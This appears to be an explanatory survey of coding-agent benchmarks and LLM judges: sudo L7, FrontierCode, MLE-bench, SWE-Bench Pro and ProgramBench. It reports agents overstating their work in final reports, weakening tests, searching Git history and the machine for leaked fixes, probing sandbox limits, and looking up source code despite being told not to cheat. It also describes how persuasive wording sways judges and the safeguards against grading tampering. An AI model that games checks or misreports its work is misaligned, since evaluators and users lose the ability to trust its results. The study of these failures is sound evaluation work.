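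The lack of outside checks matters more because Cognition sells Devin and trains models for it. All ten researchers named on the FrontierCode announcement also co-wrote the post *SWE-1.7*, in which Pan and colleagues write that Cognition has been refining its principles of good software engineering through both the benchmark and the model.

The results don't suggest that Cognition crudely favoured its own model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score on FrontierCode 1.1 within one point of Claude Fable 5.1's. Less than seven weeks later, Cognition published version 2.0, on which SWE-2's score fell by more than half and its rank fell from third to sixth among the eight models compared.

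A more serious concern is that the same people decide what good code is, train a model to write it and then grade the model by that standard. SWE-2.1 scored 41.3% on version 2.0, more than twice the 19.9% of Kimi K3.1, a newer version of the model Cognition started from. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, however, Kimi K3.1 was ahead by almost 10 points. Similarly, SWE-1.7 was level with GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but about 18 points ahead on FrontierCode.

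Another, innocent explanation is that a team that knows how to train models to write mergeable code should do well on a benchmark of mergeable code. SWE-2.1 improved on SWE-2 by 26 points on Terminal-Bench 4.1, compared with 17 on FrontierCode, so its training was not narrowly aimed at the company's own benchmark. Independent maintainers could help settle the matter by reviewing patches from SWE-2.1 and Kimi K3.1 without knowing which model wrote them.

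### Whose standard of mergeable code?

Fixing the rubrics' criteria in advance makes comparisons fairer, because every model must meet the same requirements and no reviewer can mark a patch down for looking AI-written. But the criteria still reflect the judgment of particular maintainers, and maintainers disagree. Another jsonschema maintainer might have treated the mixed use of `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` as a minor fault, and a patch with no other problem would then have lost a few points and passed.

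In the shop example, if the maintainer made the named minimum a gating criterion, the second attempt's score would fall from 0.8 to 0 without any change to the code. Review by leads and Cognition's researchers should remove some idiosyncratic choices, but it may also make the rubrics more alike than the projects' real standards are.

Lu and colleagues state that maintainers would approve any pull request that meets their criteria. A blind review like METR's could test this. Maintainers who had not written the tasks would review a mix of passing and failing patches, and their decisions would give estimates of false accepts and false rejects. The announcement reports no such trial, so a pass rate of 50% does not establish that maintainers would merge half of a model's patches.

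## sudo L7: an LLM judge that treats tests as evidence

FrontierCode grades only the patch, so an agent can misdescribe its work to the user without losing points. sudo L7, which Surge AI launched in October 2026, also grades the log and the final report. An LLM judge gives every verdict. Most tasks still include tests, but the judge considers their results as evidence, and they don't count directly toward the score.

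The "L7" in the name is the career grade of a staff engineer. A junior engineer (L3) usually receives a well-defined problem, while a staff engineer is expected to notice what the request leaves out, such as a risk nobody mentioned.

### Vague requests and hidden rubrics

Engineers at staff level or above wrote the 60 tasks. Thirty-eight use private production code from three companies, and 22 use open-source projects. The agent receives a copy of the code and a request such as "Make this faster". The right response may be a patch, a review, a rollout plan or an explanation of why the obvious change would do damage. In ten tasks, the request rests on a false premise that the agent should refute.

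Each task author started from a case where a leading model had failed, so the pass rates measure performance on hard cases rather than everyday work. This could also put the models used to find those failures at a disadvantage. To limit this, the team ran several agents on each task to check that it wasn't difficult for only one of them.

No single test suite could grade such varied responses. Each task instead has a rubric that the agent never sees, with a median of 22 criteria and 1,287 across the benchmark. Heiner and colleagues tag each criterion with one or more of eight dimensions:

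| Dimension | What it covers | Criteria | Gating criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The requested software works | 391 | 171 |
| Engineering craft | The design is secure, maintainable and suits the system | 271 | 53 |
| Verification | The agent checked its work, including edge cases | 255 | 58 |
| Thought partnership | The agent questioned bad assumptions and raised risks | 182 | 51 |
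| Communication | The agent explained its decisions and remaining limitations | 160 | 35 |
| Practical judgment | The agent reused what existed and avoided needless complexity | 106 | 14 |
| Persistence | The agent followed through and recovered from setbacks | 104 | 22 |
| Truthful reporting | The agent claimed only what it had done and checked | 90 | 66 |

Authors also give most criteria one of four severities: crux, critical, major or minor. A crux criterion states the point of the task. Work that misses a critical criterion fails, work that misses a major one may fail, and a minor one is rarely decisive. The 374 crux and critical criteria (69 and 305 respectively) are gating, about six per task. Another 90 criteria have no severity and give extra credit for going usefully beyond the request.

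Of the gating criteria, 203 (54%) have no functional-correctness tag. In 55 of the 60 tasks, an agent whose code works can still fail for poor verification, communication, reporting, persistence or thought partnership.

Surge AI keeps the real criteria private but has published an invented example. In it, a user's partners keep resending webhooks (automatic messages between companies' systems) that the user's software failed to process. The user wants the software to acknowledge the failed messages so that the partners stop resending them. The agent must either make sure that no failed message is lost or warn the user that some will be. The judge receives a note with several designs that qualify and an instruction to judge the outcome, whatever the method.

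### What the judge does with the tests

When the agent finishes, a program saves the log and every change since the starting version. In 44 tasks it also runs automated checks, mostly the repository's own tests, and marks any failures that existed before the agent began. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol running in the Codex harness, receives this material and the author's notes on the codebase. It can inspect and run the software, and in 17 tasks it can open the application in a browser. It marks each criterion as pass, partial or fail and cites its evidence.

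The judge isn't shown the severities. A program applies them afterwards, and an attempt passes only if every gating criterion received a pass. A partial counts as a miss. Hiding the severities keeps them from making the judge more lenient on criteria where a miss would fail the whole attempt. The separate scoring step also lets Surge AI rescore old attempts under a new rule without running the judge again.

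An agent might fix the online shop's free-shipping bug but fail a hidden test because it renamed `shipping_fee`. A judge that can run code could find out why the test failed, place a 50-euro order to check the fix, and accept it. It could also reject a patch that passes every test. But a judge that can overrule tests could also explain away a real failure. Heiner and colleagues do not report how often the judge's verdicts went against the test results, or whether the judge was right in those cases. Engineers could learn more about this design by checking a sample of those cases than from an overall agreement rate.

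Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives a model the narrower role of writing behavioural tests to fit each submitted solution, much as FrontierCode adapts its tests to an agent's function names. This "validation agent" follows recipes designed by experts. The verdict on behaviour comes from running the tests, which others can repeat, although the model determines what they check.

### 267 passing tests for a feature that already existed

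In one task, a user of a charitable-giving app asked the agent to let people split a donation across several organisations, as long as the parts added up to their pledge. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure and tested them thoroughly. 267 tests and four browser tests passed.

The app could already split donations, and Opus had come across the relevant code, but it built a second system anyway. A developer who changes the rules for donations must now remember to change both code paths. The attempt failed because the rubric rewards an agent for pointing to the existing feature and asking what the user needs.

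Tests for the new feature can't detect this fault, because the new feature works. A maintainer reading the patch would probably notice it, and so could an LLM judge given only the patch and the author's notes. The log also shows that Opus had seen the existing code, so a poor search didn't cause the problem.

A short question seems the better choice before a change as large as a new database structure, even though it delays the user if they already knew about the existing feature and found it inadequate. A developer might prefer to receive the code for a small change and discard it if it was unnecessary. In sudo L7 nobody answers questions, so asking ends the attempt, without penalty to the agent.

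Other tasks penalise the opposite mistake of doing exactly what the user asked. In one, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a variable in Terraform, a language for configuring servers. Deploying the corrected file could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The agent has to notice this and warn the user before anyone deploys the file.

Heiner and colleagues consider two explanations for these failures. Agents may have a single habit of accepting requests unexamined, which would cause both kinds of failure. Or agents may comply less as they scrutinize requests more, so that one trained to look for hazards would start raising needless objections. Per-task results labeled by kind of case could distinguish these explanations, but the public leaderboard gives only one pass rate per model.

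### One overstated sentence

In another task, the agent must make the fraud labels in a training dataset trustworthy. Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problems than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known labeling problems remained, and it failed. Sonnet reported that it had repaired one real bug and added checks that would reveal the other problems, and it said what it could not fix without the actual data.

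The strict rule is reasonable here because the user can't easily see the state of the labels, and someone who believes the report may train a fraud detector on bad data. But a user who checks the work anyway might prefer Opus's more extensive repairs. The pass rate doesn't show that Opus did more, though the verdicts on individual criteria can.

The rule also gives a lot of weight to how the judge interprets a single sentence. In Surge AI's internal comparison, Opus usually investigated problems more deeply, and Sonnet won mostly by being careful about what it claimed. Using this score as a training reward would encourage careful reports, which is useful, but it might also produce reports with so many caveats that users stop reading them.

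### Pass rates and their uncertainty

Nineteen models each made three attempts at every task. On the leaderboard of 13 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33.9%, Fable 5.1 passed 32.2% and GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1%. The other 13 models passed between 9.4% and 18.9%.

The benchmark makes three attempts at each of the 60 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If all 180 attempts were independent, the 95% interval around a pass rate of 50% would be about ±7.3 points. If the three attempts at each task always had the same result, there would in effect be only 60 observations, and the interval would be about ±12.7 points. The true interval is between these two.

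The cautious interval for a difference between two models is 17.3 points. The top three models are within 6.1 points of each other, so their order is unknown. The 20-point improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is larger than the interval, as are the differences for 78 of the 171 possible pairs. These intervals do not include errors by the judge, which now grades each attempt only once.

Grading more than the patch may change how models compare. In October, Cognition reported FrontierCode 2.0 scores for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra that were less than 3 points apart. On sudo L7, Opus is 15 points ahead. The criteria for reporting and judgment could explain the larger gap, but so could the tasks. The gap could also be due to chance, because 15 points is within the cautious interval.

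### How often engineers agree with the judge

Surge AI compared three candidate judges with software engineers on attempts at 14 tasks. For five of these tasks, a second engineer repeated the labelling without seeing the first engineer's labels. The table shows how often each rater agreed with the first engineer on those five tasks:

| | Second engineer | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
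|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on single criteria (293) | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Which of two attempts is better (15 pairs) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

The models did as well as the second engineer on individual criteria. The two engineers disagreed on about one verdict in seven, even with written criteria, so no judge could always agree with both.

The table does not include GPT-6 Sol, the production judge, so the result is weaker support for sudo L7's scores than it first appears. Heiner and colleagues say an internal comparison found GPT-6 Sol on par with leading models at a much lower price, but they give no figures.

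The engineers' labels were also not fully independent of the models. When all three candidates gave the same verdict, both engineers saw it before confirming or overturning it. People tend to accept a plausible answer they have already seen, which would raise every agreement rate in the top row. If the models were unanimous on 75% of the verdicts and the first engineer confirmed 95% of those, a model could reach 85% agreement overall while agreeing with the engineer on only 55% of the disputed verdicts, where a judge's skill matters most.

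The study covers only five tasks, so a few unusual rubrics could shift the results considerably. It also doesn't report separate agreement rates for gating criteria or for whether the whole attempt should pass. These rates matter because an error can change the grade only if it is on one of the six or so gating criteria.

GPT-6 Astra picked the better attempt in 9 of 15 cases, only slightly better than guessing, although its verdicts on single criteria were as good as the other models'. This may be bad luck, since the 95% interval runs from 32% to 84%. But a judge can get most criteria right and still rank two attempts wrongly if its errors fall on the criteria that matter most. Anyone using a judge to choose between attempts should test how often it picks the better one.

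### Agreement beyond chance

A high agreement rate can also come from a shared tendency to give the same answer. If two engineers each pass 80% of criteria at random, they will agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 if half of the criteria pass, but only 0.53 if 80% pass. Heiner and colleagues report neither kappa nor the pass rate for the labelled criteria, so readers cannot calculate kappa themselves.

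In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 129 tasks from real users' sessions with coding agents and tried to calibrate a judge to human scores. Their rubric covers 11 dimensions of accuracy, code quality and user experience, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Two annotators independently scored 56 pieces of work, and the researchers revised the rubric until the annotators' agreement was high. A third annotator then reviewed the work and both sets of scores to set reference scores.

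The judge did not agree well enough with the reference when given the same rubric as the annotators. Annotators could use their experience to decide whether a defect was serious, but the judge needed explicit thresholds, boundary cases and instructions on which evidence to inspect. The researchers revised these instructions over several rounds without changing the reference.

The calibrated judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether work deserved a zero or something better. The human annotators' figure was 92.9%, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the judge can partly replace human assessment. Kappa, calculated on all three grades, gives a less favourable picture:

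| Comparison | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| The two annotators with each other | 0.34 |
| The judge with each annotator | 0.14 |
| The annotators with the reference | 0.54 |
| The judge with the reference | 0.17 |

The annotators' 0.54 is inflated because the person who set the reference had seen their scores. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, and there the judge's agreement is still less than half the human level. The researchers also appear to have measured the judge's agreement on the same work they used to calibrate it, so it might do worse on new work.

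The judge's kappa nearly matched the annotators' on architecture (0.39 against 0.40) but was far lower on whether the code runs properly (0.29 against 0.76), even though the judge had evidence from running the software. On robustness its kappa was exactly 0, as happens when a judge gives every piece of work the same grade.

On average, the judge's grades were 0.02 points higher than the reference on a scale from 0 to 2. The judge may therefore estimate the average quality of many pieces of work reasonably well but still grade individual pieces poorly. Nearly constant grades would also hide real differences between models.

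Shi and colleagues then tested whether the judge's feedback was useful. When models revised their work using instructions based on the judge's criticisms, their scores rose by an average of 10.05 points, compared with about 4.3 points when they received only the original request again. One model had built the back end of a workflow-management program but left a placeholder in place of the user interface. After the feedback, it added working pages and forms.

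Repairs like that are real improvements. But the judge whose criticisms guided the revisions also scored the results, so some of the gain could come from matching what that judge scores highly. Engineers could separate these effects by comparing the two kinds of revision blind.

### False alarms and missed bugs

An agreement rate also doesn't separate false accepts from false rejects. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* measured both by giving five models a correct and a buggy version of each of more than 700 small programming tasks. The models had to decide from the description and the code alone whether the code met the requirement. They answered yes or no, either without comment or followed by an explanation. The table gives the results for HumanEval, one of the three task collections, together with *J*, the measure of a grader's usefulness as a training reward (1 minus both error rates):

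| Model | Buggy code accepted | Correct code rejected | *J* | *J* when asked to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 35.9% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 0.26 | 0.07 |

False rejects of correct programs were much more common than false accepts of buggy ones. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation eliminated its false accepts but raised its false-reject rate to 58.5%, and also asking for a fix raised that rate to 73.2%. Asking a model to find and fix faults evidently encourages it to report faults that don't exist.

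Missed bugs were more common on QuixBugs, a collection of classic algorithms with small defects. Gemini accepted 22.5% of the buggy programs there and Mistral accepted 40%.

In 48.2% of the false rejections, the model's stated reason was a logic error, and it often named no input on which the code would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement the model had invented, and complaints about style were rare.

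These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they could not run the code. A judge that can run it can check a suspected logic error by trying the input. The researchers propose a similar filter, which runs tests on both the original program and the model's suggested fix, so that a rejection doesn't rest on the model's judgment alone. The sudo L7 judge can run tests to check functional correctness, but not to decide whether a report was candid enough, so it still depends on reading for many of the gating criteria.

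### Judges swayed by wording and presentation

When a judge has to rely on reading, its verdict may depend on how the work is presented. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave pairs of code samples, one good and one bad, to three models and asked which sample was better. They then added a note without changing the code, such as one saying that most developers preferred one style or that one answer was a refined version.

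The notes often moved the verdict towards the sample they favoured. This raised accuracy when that sample was better and lowered it, sometimes drastically, when it was not. On a task about writing tests, a GPT-based judge's accuracy fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when the note mentioned irrelevant qualities such as formatting. Guessing would give 50%. In some settings, the notes changed which models ranked highest.

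Two of the three judges were small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and choosing between two samples differs from applying a detailed criterion to one attempt, so the size of the effect in sudo L7 could be quite different. But the sudo L7 judge also reads the agent's own account of the work, which may sound confident or cite good practice. Surge AI could rewrite some final reports in a different tone, with the same facts, and check whether the verdicts change.

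Text inside the code can have a similar effect. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) compared versions of programs in five languages that behaved identically but looked different. The differences in appearance influenced every judge tested. Some additions led judges to accept incorrect code, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. An honest programmer might cause these errors by accident, but a model trained against such a judge could learn to cause them.

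A judge may also favour work by its own model or a close relative. Heiner and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since their judge, GPT-6 Sol, comes from the same developer as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They note that both models rank below the three leading Claude models, so favouritism did not decide the top places. It could still have raised the two models' scores relative to the 13 below them. Regrading a sample of attempts with another developer's model would give an estimate of the effect.

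### Protecting the grading process

The sudo L7 judge works in the same container the agent used, so anything the agent leaves there could affect the grade. Surge AI's safeguards have several purposes.

Some measures keep the agent from finding the answer. Agents have no web access and can reach only the service that runs their model. They cannot see the repository's history before the starting version, and the rubric enters the container only after they finish.

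Other safeguards make sure the judge sees what really happened. The program that records the agent's changes ignores repository settings that could hide an edit. Changes to the tests appear beside the test results, so the judge can notice if the agent weakened a test to make it pass. The system also stops any programs the agent left running.

Separate measures keep the agent's files and output from acting as instructions to the judge. The judge ignores configuration and instruction files left in the workspace, and the system marks test output as material to be examined. The system takes the verdict directly from the judge, not from a file the agent could have changed, and checks that nobody has altered the judge's software.

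These measures address interference with the grading process, but they can't stop ordinary comments or a confident report from influencing the judge. To limit that influence, sudo L7 relies on the judge to compare the agent's claims with the log and the code. The system also flags signs of tampering in each attempt, but Heiner and colleagues do not say how many attempts it flagged or how a flag affects the score.

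## MLE-bench and repository tasks: detecting copied solutions

sudo L7 gives its agents no web access, which keeps them from looking up an answer. Many coding tasks already have a solution somewhere online, and an agent that finds it can submit correct, readable code without having solved anything. Evaluators can look for signs of copying in the submitted code and the log, or they can try to put every existing solution out of reach.

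### Three checks side by side

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) combines a score, a log check and a copying check. The benchmark, which OpenAI released in October 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a dataset. An agent has up to 24 hours to train a model and submit a file of predictions.

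A program compares the agent's predictions with held-out answers and works out whether the result would have earned a medal in the original competition. The main metric is the share of attempts that earn at least bronze. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, so in those cases MLE-bench uses a new test set made from the public training data, which a model may have seen in training. In early experiments, the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset. The rules therefore require the predictions to come from a model the agent has trained, and they forbid looking at other people's solutions.

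A language model checks the log and code for violations. It answers three questions: did the agent write the predictions by hand, did it get help from another language model, and did it try to reach data or code without authorisation? The main text names GPT-4o as the model, but the appendix with the results names the smaller GPT-4o mini. The team ran the check on every medal-winning submission:

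| Agent | Flagged for handwritten predictions | Flagged for unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview in AIDE | 14.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o in AIDE | 0.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B in AIDE | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AIDE | 5.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o in MLAB | 6.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o in OpenHands | 0% | 0% |

AIDE, MLAB and OpenHands are harnesses. The check flagged no submissions for using another language model. It flagged some for other reasons, but human reviewers found that all of these flags were false alarms.

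If flags had led to automatic disqualification, those false alarms would have lowered o1-preview's medal rate from 16.9% to about 14.5%, while GPT-4o's would have stayed near 8.7%. The review also doesn't measure how many violations the check missed, because that would require knowing which attempts broke the rules.

To detect copied code, Chan and colleagues used Dolos, a tool that teachers use to find plagiarism in programming assignments. They compared each medal-winning submission with the top 50 public notebooks (documents that mix code and explanation) from the same competition. Under the benchmark's rules, a similarity above 60% to any notebook disqualifies the attempt and triggers a review. No submission exceeded the threshold.

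### How a similarity tool compares code

Dolos first splits code into tokens, the smallest units of a programming language, and ignores the particular names that a programmer chose. Suppose the online shop's corrected function is public, and an agent submits the second version below:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total >= FREE_SHIPPING_MINIMUM:
        return 0
    return 5

def delivery_cost(amount):
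    if amount >= THRESHOLD:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The tool replaces each name and number with a general label, which turns both functions into the same sequence of 15 tokens, starting with `def NAME ( NAME ) : if`. It then takes overlapping fragments of *k* tokens. If *k* is 4, the first fragment is `def NAME ( NAME`, the second is `NAME ( NAME )`, and there are 12 in all. From the tokens in each fragment, the tool calculates a number called a fingerprint. The similarity score is based on the share of fingerprints that two files have in common. Here the score is 100%, so the new names don't hide the copy.

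A modest rewrite does hide it:

```python
def delivery_cost(amount):
    return 0 if amount >= THRESHOLD else 5
```

This version has 11 fragments, four of which also occur in the original. Across both files, 8 of 23 fragments match, a similarity of 35%. An agent could easily have produced this version by reading the original and rephrasing it, but the similarity is far below a 60% threshold.

The tool can also flag honest work. A function that charges adults 20 euros and children 10 euros for a ticket would have the same 15 tokens as `shipping_fee`, and therefore a similarity of 100%. Programs for the same Kaggle competition also tend to share conventional steps, such as loading the data and writing the predictions to a file.

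Longer fragments reduce these chance matches but make copies easier to miss. MLE-bench used Dolos's default fragment length of 23 tokens. A 100-token program has 78 fragments of that length, and four evenly spaced changes to its structure can alter all of them. The shop function has fewer than 23 tokens, so it produces no fragments.

Finding zero cases in MLE-bench therefore rules out only long, nearly literal copying from the 50 notebooks checked for each competition. Agents could still have paraphrased code, copied it from elsewhere, or borrowed a strategy. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reuse of high-level strategies is hard to detect.

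Similarity is even less informative for a patch to an existing repository. The agent's file and the reference solution start from the same code, so the whole files would be nearly identical even if the agent did nothing. Comparing only the changed lines avoids this, but often leaves too little code to judge. For example, the correct fix for the shop changes one operator. For tasks like this, evidence of copying has to come from the log or from what the agent could access.

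### What the MLE-bench leaderboard checks

OpenAI still offers the log check and the similarity tool with the benchmark's code as extra features, but the leaderboard has relied mainly on what developers disclose. In February 2026, it listed whether each entry had available source code and known leakage. For newer entries, OpenAI marked leakage when the developers reported using leaked test answers. Seven of the ten highest-ranked entries had no public source code.

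Some competitions also leak their answers through the files given to the agent. OpenAI lists four such cases. In one, about requests for free pizza, a single data field reveals the outcome. OpenAI postponed the fixes to a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating existing results.

A dispute that month involved an alleged use of test answers that neither detector was designed to find. In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (2026) submitted results for an agent system that repeatedly improves its own solutions. Another user read the system's code and objected that it graded each version against the private test answers and used the score to decide which versions to develop further. A program developed this way need not resemble any public notebook, and the agent need not break into anything to get the scores, because its developers' software supplies them.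 A benchmark maintainer replied that source code and full details of the method were not mandatory, and accepted the submission.

The rules had tightened by May. In *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, warlockee (2026) declared that the harness did not expose signals from the test set to the agent during its attempts. warlockee also mentions a pause on new entries since 24 April and a separate table for an earlier system that had used such feedback. Such a declaration is easy to check only when the code is public. LoongFlow's critics could examine its method because its developers had published it, while a competitor that published nothing would have avoided that scrutiny.

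### Probing models for remembered fixes

Repository tasks usually come from merged pull requests, so the fix may be in a model's training data. OpenAI tested for this in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified by using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

GPT-5 received each task's description, tests and reference solution. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it knew, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the other model, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

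All three models reproduced a reference solution or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Some examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 was told that a Django login function should not query the database when the username is `None`, and it produced the exact condition from the fix. Half of that condition follows from the hint, but the other half, a check for a missing password, does not. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini received only a task's identifier and returned details of the issue, the corrected pattern for usernames and the line numbers of the change. It could hardly have worked these out from the identifier.

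These results show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much this raised their scores, because GPT-5 was trying to extract the answers and an ordinary task prompt doesn't do that. OpenAI has some evidence of an effect on scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, including one that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The same GPT-5 probes found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

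Chan and colleagues had tried to measure the effect directly. They estimated how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition from the average probability it gave to each token of the competition's main page and popular discussion posts. Familiarity did not correlate with the agent's results. They also rewrote all 75 task descriptions to hide where they came from, and the medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%.

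The rewriting experiment is the more useful test, because a model can remember a solution without benefiting from it. But the standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the experiment could have missed a drop of two points, almost a quarter of the score. A model might also recognise a competition from its data. The result applies to GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models OpenAI probed in 2026.

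### Fixes left inside the repository

An agent that doesn't remember the fix may still be able to find it in the repository. Benchmark makers usually copy a project's full repository and move it back to its state before the fix. Git, the system that stores the project's history, doesn't immediately delete the later changes, so unless the makers remove them carefully, the solution may still be on the agent's machine.

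The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, found agents using this route on SWE-Bench Pro and searching the internet for the fixed code. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS replaced the visible history with a single starting commit, blocked access to GitHub, and restored the original history only when grading began.

CAIS used its repaired setup to test several models, mostly in Terminus-2, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line. It also ran three of them in OpenAI's Codex CLI to see whether it could reproduce OpenAI's figures:

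| Model | Repaired setup, Terminus-2 | Repaired setup, Codex CLI | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the repairs, because the developers' figures come from different runs, possibly with different settings, and CAIS did not publish scores for its own setup with the leaks open. In Codex CLI, the scores are 0.3 to 3.7 points below OpenAI's, which could reflect the repairs, other differences or chance. Opus 4.6 scored higher in the repaired setup than in Anthropic's report. The choice of harness made a much larger difference for the two smaller GPT models.

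The repairs block GitHub but not every other site that might hold a copy of the code, and they leave the original history in a hidden location on the machine until grading. CAIS warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive and that stronger models may find other ways around them.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied what agents do when the answer is unavailable. The 20 tasks came from the large open-source projects Linux, FFmpeg (video software) and LLVM (a compiler project). Gui blocked the network, removed all later history from the repositories and made the environment read-only, so the agents could study the code and propose a fix but not edit anything. Eight models attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline.

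The study sorts agents' searches for the answer into three levels of severity. At the lowest level, the agent looks for changes made after the starting point in the repository's ordinary records or on the project's website. At the middle level, it searches Git's internal storage for deleted changes. At the highest level, it searches the machine outside the repository for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probes the limits of the sandbox (the isolated environment in which it runs).

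Nearly every model made such attempts. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model did so. The other two tasks were easy ones, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched in nine, while Kimi K2.7 was marked only for inspecting installed packages in a task about a failing build. Opus 4.8 was marked for the same behaviour on that task and for nothing else in the study. Gui considers this ordinary engineering, since the build depends on those packages.

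In one attempt at fixing a timing bug in Linux, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository at the starting commit and that the fix might still be there. It searched the history, Git's storage, the network and the file system, found nothing, and went back to planning a fix. GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that FFmpeg had fixed the bug it was working on and tried to download the current code. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code it had.

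None of these searches led to a copied solution. Some of the marked behaviour is also ambiguous, because an engineer might list installed libraries for many reasons. Gui doesn't describe any instruction against looking for an existing fix. If there was none, looking at the project's website seems a reasonable first step, since a developer who asks for a bug to be fixed would often be glad to learn that the project has already fixed it. Probing the sandbox or searching for hidden tests is much harder to excuse.

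Gui argues that the models learned to search for answers because their training environments leaked them. That fits the way rewards work, and the differences between models suggest that training matters. But the study doesn't compare versions of a model trained with and without leaks, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The models could also have learned from human engineers that an upstream repository is a good place to look.

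### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In another type of task, the agent gets a working program and must write a new one that behaves the same way. It can run the original as often as it likes but cannot read its source code. If the original were the online shop, the agent could enter orders of 49, 50 and 51 euros, see what the program charged and infer the rule. The tests compare only the two programs' behaviour, so the agent can choose any design.

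*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 of these tasks, built from open-source projects ranging from small command-line tools to FFmpeg and the database SQLite. Copying is a serious risk because every program's source code is public. The team therefore cuts off the internet, removes the source code and sets the program's permissions so that the agent can run it but not read it. The team also copies the finished program into a fresh container, because files left over from building it might reveal how it works.

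None of the nine models fully solved a task in the main experiment, published in May 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test and nobody has flagged the attempt for cheating.

The researchers then restored internet access for four models but still told them not to cheat. Nine LLM judges read each log and checked whether the model had found the source code or submitted a program that merely calls the original. The researchers flagged an attempt if most judges saw a violation.

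| Model | Tasks flagged with internet access |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% |

Looking up the source code was by far the most common violation. Unlike the agents in Gui's study, these agents were explicitly told not to cheat, which makes their behaviour harder to defend. GPT-5 mini's low violation rate may be due to stopping too early to look for the source code, rather than to greater honesty. In the main experiment, it averaged only 15 model calls per task, compared with 475 for Sonnet 4.6.

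For the three stronger models, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that reliable detection remains elusive, which may be too pessimistic. If a single dissenting judge counts as disagreement, nine judges who each err independently on 7% of tasks would disagree on 48% of them, but their majority vote would almost always be right. However, judges built on similar models probably share some of their mistakes, and measuring how often the majority is wrong would require logs with known violations.

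Blocking internet access doesn't remove code a model has memorized. To make memorized code less useful, the researchers also required agents to write in a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and changed little for the rest. The agents used Python more often under this rule, so some may have gained by switching to a language they handle better. A model could also translate memorized code, so the experiment is a weak test of recall. The agents' programs are better evidence against literal copying, because they tended to put everything in one file and their structure differed sharply from that of the human code.

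*ProgramBench Vetted*, from the company Vetto, is a set of 50 tasks in the same format as ProgramBench. After finding problems in an audit of the released ProgramBench tasks, Vetto added checks for leaks in the environment and agents that deliberately try to exploit each task.

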